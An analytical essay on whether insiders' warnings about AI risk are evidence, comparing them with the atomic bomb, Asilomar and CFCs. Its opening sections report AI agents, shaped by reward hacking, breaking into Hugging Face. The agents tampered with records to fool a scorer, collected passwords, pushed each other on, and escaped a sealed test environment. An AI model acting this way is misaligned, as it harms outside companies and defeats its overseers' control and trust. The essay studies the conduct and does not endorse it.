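The transcripts contradict Fortune's initial report (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised that the attack was outside the task. Such text may not reveal a model's inner workings, but the models had enough information to stop, and more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

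*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, predicted this kind of behaviour. It described reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The standard example was an AI player in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The paper was right about the mechanism ten years before reward hacking led to a break-in at another company.

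Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In one of its tests, Claude broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed and accessed the systems of three real companies.

Outsiders could not verify everything. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and mostly studied the week of the attack. The company could remove confidential details from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The explanation of how training produced the behaviour is OpenAI's own.

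### Loss of control and extinction

For several days in July, OpenAI literally lost control of its agents, which were attacking Hugging Face without the knowledge of the people responsible for them. Staff had noticed some unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how important these were. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

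This fell far short of the permanent loss of control that Christiano fears. The agents were trying to pass a test. They tampered with records of their actions to fool the scorer, and the investigators found no sign in the reasoning they examined that the agents meant to deceive people. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the runs. It had also given the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, and the main model was a research prototype it never intended to release.

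More worryingly, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Researchers have long warned that AI might seek power because access and resources help with almost any goal. The agents also persuaded each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

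Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security would have prevented most of this, since the agents escaped through a server that had more access than it needed. But a leading AI company had not taken those precautions, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

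How much the incident should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under the theory that people will keep control of AI. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the rival theory, that people will eventually lose control, and that an incident like this was 50% likely by now if they will. If it was only 10% likely under the first theory, the probability of losing control should rise from 10% to 36%. If it was 40% likely, because new software often has security failures, the probability should rise only to about 12%. Few people on either side had published such estimates beforehand, so both sides can now say they expected something like it.

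On extinction, there are only opinions to compare. Grace, who wrote the study of Asilomar, also led a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hinton's estimate is higher, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

| Who | Event | Probability |
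|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament (median) | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10–20% |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. When Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, double the 5% for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question probably affected the answers as much as any evidence did.

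If the risk is constant, Coxon's estimate implies about a 1% chance of extinction each year, roughly 200 times the superforecasters' figure. Yet ten years without extinction would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. Choosing between the estimates therefore requires evidence about the steps that would lead to extinction. So far, that evidence is strong for the early steps and weak for the last ones.

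### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products to sell them, since a model that might destroy the world sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI "also reads as a positioning statement". His September essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read it, though he took Amodei at his word.

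OpenAI's report on the July attack has a trace of this. The report was embarrassing to publish, but the company still described its models in it as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative".

A more serious version of the objection is that regulation could weaken competition. Strict rules burden small companies more than large ones, and a limit on the speed of progress could preserve the leaders' advantage. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are already so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. In July, Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei instead called for a crackdown on companies that train their models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights. When Amodei called for a slowdown, China's Global Times in effect accused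 him of seeking a "regulatory monopoly" for the United States.

The best reply comes from people who lost something by speaking. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, but at 75 he was also ready to retire. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had resigned before his Anthropic shares vested. Bengio is a university professor with no frontier model to sell.

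These people's sacrifices, like Adamala's, make it hard to see them as salesmen, but show only that they believe what they say. Those who resign in protest are also likely to be the most worried people at their companies, so their estimates are a poor guide to what a typical colleague thinks.

Executives have a weaker reply because they have kept their positions. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi grants that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. He thinks its safety efforts are still "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence.

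Amodei's most concrete offer was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. That is an odd thing to do for publicity alone, because the evaluators could find that a company's warnings or reassurances were false. Commercial interest can also bias people who play down the danger. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and businesses that build on open-weight models would lose from tighter rules.

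## What the earlier cases can and cannot show about AI warnings

Nobody can yet check the most serious AI warnings against events, so people on both sides of the debate look to earlier warnings by scientists. Some cite them as examples of scientists who were right to worry, others as examples of needless fear. To learn more from these cases, they have to explain when a warning counts as evidence and how closely the earlier cases resemble AI.

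### How people use the history

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared AI to atmospheric ignition in July 2026 while commenting on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by AI company employees that he signed. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). In the comments copied by akrolsmir, Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway. He feared that an arms race with China would push countries into taking similar risks with AI.

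One can object that Zhao has the history wrong. The physicists did worry that nitrogen in the air might ignite, but those who had seen the calculations before the Trinity test did not think they were taking that risk. His version is closer to Pearl Buck's doubtful account, in which Compton knowingly accepted a very small risk.

Zhao's main point was about rivalry, and another episode from the same project supports it better. Many of the physicists joined because they feared a German bomb, but almost all of them kept working after Allied intelligence found that Germany was nowhere near having one.

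Leo Gao, who also works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design better ones still. This comparison is more exact than Zhao's. A chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other, and AI progress would likewise run away only if each improvement sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

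Physicists measured the number of neutrons per fission within months of discovering fission, but AI researchers have no agreed measurement of the corresponding number for AI. Nicholas Joseph, who leads training of Claude's base models at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the statement that the models do more of the work every month and that he was not sure "if or where it tops out".

Ord and Zhao use the history more carefully in two longer studies. Ord chose the atomic bomb partly because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, which lets historians compare their attempts. He expected newer technologies to develop differently. He hoped AI would avoid an arms race like the bomb's because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI was not a weapon, but four years later Zhao was warning about such a race.

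Grace studied Asilomar because making AI safe seemed unusually hard, and she wanted to know whether people had succeeded at anything similar. She found that recombinant DNA and AI both involved new kinds of risk, complicated predictions and little chance to learn from mistakes. But eminent biologists had led the response to recombinant DNA, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least 15 years away.

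Both differences have since shrunk. Several of the best-known AI researchers have signed warnings, and some of the dangers they describe are much closer. Asilomar is therefore a better comparison now than when Grace wrote, although she pointed out that it adds only one data point.

### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles for developing AI, which thousands of people have signed.

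Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the institute borrowed the prestige of the 1975 meeting and repeated its main fault, which was to let people with a stake in a technology decide which of its dangers to discuss. They add that the 2017 meeting left out leading critics of the AI industry, and that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination.

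The complaint about attention is reasonable as a point about priorities, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The complaint about invitations is relevant to that question, because if organisers invite people who already share their concerns, their agreement is weak evidence that the concerns are justified.

The 2017 principles were also much vaguer than the rules of 1975. A biologist could look up which laboratory and which bacteria an experiment required. The AI principles call for things like a healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers, and it would be hard to show that anyone had broken that rule. The biologists also stopped their experiments before they met to write rules, while the institute did not call for a pause until 2023, six years after the principles, and the leading AI companies carried on.

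### Calculating a "Compton constant"

The institute's president is Max Tegmark, the physicist who wrote with Bostrom about doomsday catastrophes. In May 2025 he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". PC Gamer reports that his own estimate was 90%. He wanted several companies to agree on a method, which he thought would create political pressure for safety measures.

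The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* says that Compton approved the bomb test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. That misstates Buck's figure of three in one million, which is also unreliable. The physicists' own papers give physical quantities rather than a probability.

A probability for AI would depend heavily on guesswork, because of the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that its argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the total is

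$$0.9\times0.000001+0.1\times0.1\approx0.01$$

or 1%, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Tegmark's 90% is just as exposed. If there is an even chance that his argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, his estimate falls to 50%.

Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, calls figures of this kind "cargo cult science", meaning work that imitates the outward form of science without its substance. He was thinking of probabilities that come from polls of scientists or other doubtful calculations. (Barak later signed the 2026 statement as an OpenAI employee.)

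The best defence of Tegmark's proposal is that publishing a calculation lets critics challenge its assumptions. Fouchier's estimate for his bird flu laboratory was probably far too low, but because he listed his assumptions, Lipsitch and Inglesby could show which ones were arbitrary. AI companies could also follow the physicists more closely by stating what a system would need to do to escape control, then measuring how far each new model falls short. That would be more useful than a single probability, at least while models still fall short.

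### When a warning is evidence

A warning from insiders is evidence of danger only if they are more likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not. If they are equally likely to warn either way, outsiders learn nothing about the danger from the warning, however sincere or expert the insiders are.

Suppose that insiders warn about 80% of dangerous technologies and 20% of safe ones, and that before hearing any warning, someone gives a new technology a 5% chance of being dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a warning is

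$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.95}=\frac{0.04}{0.23}\approx0.17$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, 50 are dangerous, and insiders warn about 40 of them. They also warn about 190 of the 950 safe ones. So 40 of the 230 warnings, or about 17%, are correct.

So a warning from fairly reliable insiders more than triples the probability of danger, but five out of six such warnings are false alarms. Silence is also informative, because only 10 of the 770 technologies that insiders say nothing about (1.3%) are dangerous.

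The answer depends strongly on how often insiders warn about safe technologies:

| Warn when dangerous | Warn when safe | Ratio | A 5% chance of danger becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 46% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% |

More warnings add evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Five fully independent warnings, each four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 98%. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are far from independent, because most work for a few companies, see much the same evidence and talk to each other. Their statement deserves more weight than one person's warning, but far less than a thousand times as much.

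Disagreement from other insiders, such as LeCun's view that the fears are ridiculous, is evidence against the warnings. It would therefore be useful to know how often a field splits this way over a technology that later proves dangerous.

A count of how often warnings prove right is also of little use if it treats very different statements as the same warning. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, signed the statement but wrote that he did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who also works there, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

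### Why famous cases cannot supply the rates

To estimate the two rates, a historian would have to sort past technologies by whether they were dangerous and whether insiders warned about them. In nearly all the famous cases, insiders did warn. These cases give some idea of how often warnings are correct, but they cannot show how often insiders miss a real danger or rightly say nothing.

Some of the missed dangers were very serious. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta who signed the 2026 statement, pointed to the treaty that protects the ozone layer as a model for AI. But the chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 considered them unusually safe, and companies made them for more than 40 years before two university chemists explained, in 1974, how they could destroy ozone. The ozone case shows that countries can act on a warning, but also that the people who develop a product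 can fail to see what it will do.

Warnings about harms that never happened are even harder to find. Few people now remember Allan Campbell's fear that bacteria given new genes for taking nitrogen from the air might cause a catastrophe. His warning survives because historians studied Asilomar in unusual detail. Other scientists must have raised worries with a colleague, got a good answer and never written anything down.

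This can distort the record badly. In the example, 40 of the 230 warnings were correct. If historians remember nine-tenths of the correct warnings and a tenth of the false ones, the record will contain 36 correct warnings and 19 false ones. Insiders will seem to have been right 65% of the time, when the true figure is 17%.

Warnings that prevented disasters can bias the record the other way, because people may forget them or mistake them for false alarms. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

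Even a more systematic search left out warnings that everyone ignored. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which private actors had organised a response, and found only six that were somewhat similar to AI, including Szilard's 1939 campaign and Asilomar.

Even a fair sample of that size would be too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose a historian picked five safe technologies at random and found that insiders had warned about one of them. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 72%. If insiders warn about 80% of dangerous technologies, a warning could then raise a 5% chance of danger to anything from under 6% to almost 90%. The 17% in the example therefore illustrates the method and is not an estimate for AI.

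### How close is the comparison?

There are too few cases to draw conclusions by counting them, so we can instead ask whether AI resembles the earlier ones in ways that affect how much a warning can be trusted.

| | Atmospheric ignition | Nuclear arms race | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theory limit the risk? | Yes, by large margins | No | Only in part | No |
| Is there a cheap, safe test? | Yes, for the key reactions | No | Yes, for most steps | For some behaviour |
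| What does the harm depend on? | Physics | Governments | Biology, and misuse | Engineering and human choices |
| Who works in the field? | A handful of theorists | A huge secret state project | A small, mostly academic group | Thousands of people, many in rival companies |
| Did those who warned keep working? | Yes, after calculating | Almost all, until the war ended | They paused some experiments | Most have |

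The largest difference between the atomic cases and AI is that the physicists had better theory to predict from. In LA-602, they could show that hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it. Barak notes that they also estimated with pen and paper how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and roughly predicted how plutonium would behave before anyone had made it. AI researchers can predict near-term results on particular benchmarks fairly well, but not how those results will affect the world.

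Barak makes the bomb sound easier to foresee than it was, since in early 1939 Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. But once physicists considered the right material, they had the equations to work out whether it could. AI researchers have no equation for when a system would become impossible to control. Their warnings resemble Teller's 1942 question about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere more than Bethe's calculations in reply. Their colleagues' reassurances have no firmer basis.

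The comparison with recombinant DNA is closer on testing. Rowe and Martin could test one step of the feared chain by giving mice the cloned DNA of a mouse virus. AI companies regularly test their models for dangerous behaviour, but the attack on Hugging Face began during such a test, so even the tests are not always safe. The most important question is whether a model that obeys its instructions when it has little power will still obey them when it has more. It might not, and nobody has an easy way to find out. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

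The parts of a warning that depend on physics deserve more trust than the parts that depend on how people will behave. The atomic scientists were good at predicting how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb but poor at predicting what governments would do with their bombs. AI researchers probably have a similar advantage in judging what models will be able to do. They have much less advantage in judging how China will respond to an American slowdown, the subject of Zhao's warning.

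AI also differs from a bomb because making it more capable can make it safer. Barak's example is self-driving cars. In cybersecurity, attackers can use AI to find flaws in software and defenders can use it to repair them, and he thinks it is unclear which side gains more. So a researcher can correctly predict a powerful model without showing that it will do more harm than good.

Berg wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate research in a field, "it will simply be too late" for Asilomar's approach. Participants at an anniversary meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, decided that the approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement was easier in the 1970s because the field was small and less competitive. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists a small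 field among the conditions that make self-governance more likely.

These points are about whether researchers can act together, but commercial interests also affect how credible a warning is. Some employees have a reason to stay quiet, and some executives have a reason to make their products sound powerful. Without knowing which incentive is stronger, outsiders can't tell whether to give a company scientist's warning more or less weight than a professor's.

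The biologists of 1974 put off their own experiments, but most of the AI researchers who warn about AI are still building it. Joseph trains the models whose progress worries him. Swante Scholz wrote that his employer, Google, may be making a catastrophe more likely by taking part in the AI race.

They may still be sincere. Many Manhattan Project scientists kept working because they feared what would happen if Germany finished first, and an AI researcher can have the same fear about a rival company. But signing a statement takes much less sacrifice than giving up an experiment, so people are more willing to do it even when there is little danger. A signature is therefore weaker evidence than Berg's decision in 1971. OpenAI's pause in some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than a signature, because the company lost time.

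### Should outsiders defer to insiders?

One reason to defer to insiders is that AI companies use their models for months before the public can. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Anyone who judged AI by the public models would not have known what the newest ones could do.

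Insiders have also done better than outsiders on such questions. The atomic scientists predicted the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately than General Groves did, and AI experts underestimated AI progress by less than the superforecasters did. Finally, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed catastrophe. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months, while an epidemic could have killed thousands.

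Sceptics can reply that all of this only supports trusting insiders about what AI can do, which few people now dispute. The physicists who expected world government or war also had inside knowledge, and they were still wrong. Without evidence that a danger is reasonably likely, the argument about costs would justify acting on any story that was frightening enough. Slowing AI down also has risks. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the statement, wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands.

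The main argument against deferring to insiders is that some people enter a field because it seems dangerous, and they are likely to warn about it even if it turns out to be safe. Dotiwalla, for example, wrote that he chose a career in AI safety because he believed that AI could go very well or very badly. If many insiders chose their field this way, they might warn about 60% of safe technologies instead of 20%, and their warnings would raise the estimated chance of danger from 5% to only about 7%.

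Sceptics can also point to the companies' behaviour. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they claim to support. His example was OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, for compulsory outside audits.

Defenders can reasonably reply that self-selection can explain why safety researchers warn, but is less convincing for people who joined to build the technology, such as Joseph, and even less so for people who were calm and then changed their minds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been one of the leading advocates of faster AI development. Axios reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. He has commercial reasons for much of what he says, but a lifelong tendency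 to worry does not explain his warning.

Their reply on lobbying is less complete. A company's lobbyists do not speak for the employees who sign statements, and a company that issued warnings just to bring in regulation would be unlikely to pay to defeat audits. But it might want only the rules that suited it and lobby against the rest. Bores's audits would help to settle the argument, because inspectors could check some of what insiders say about their models, and outsiders would not have to rely as much on trust.
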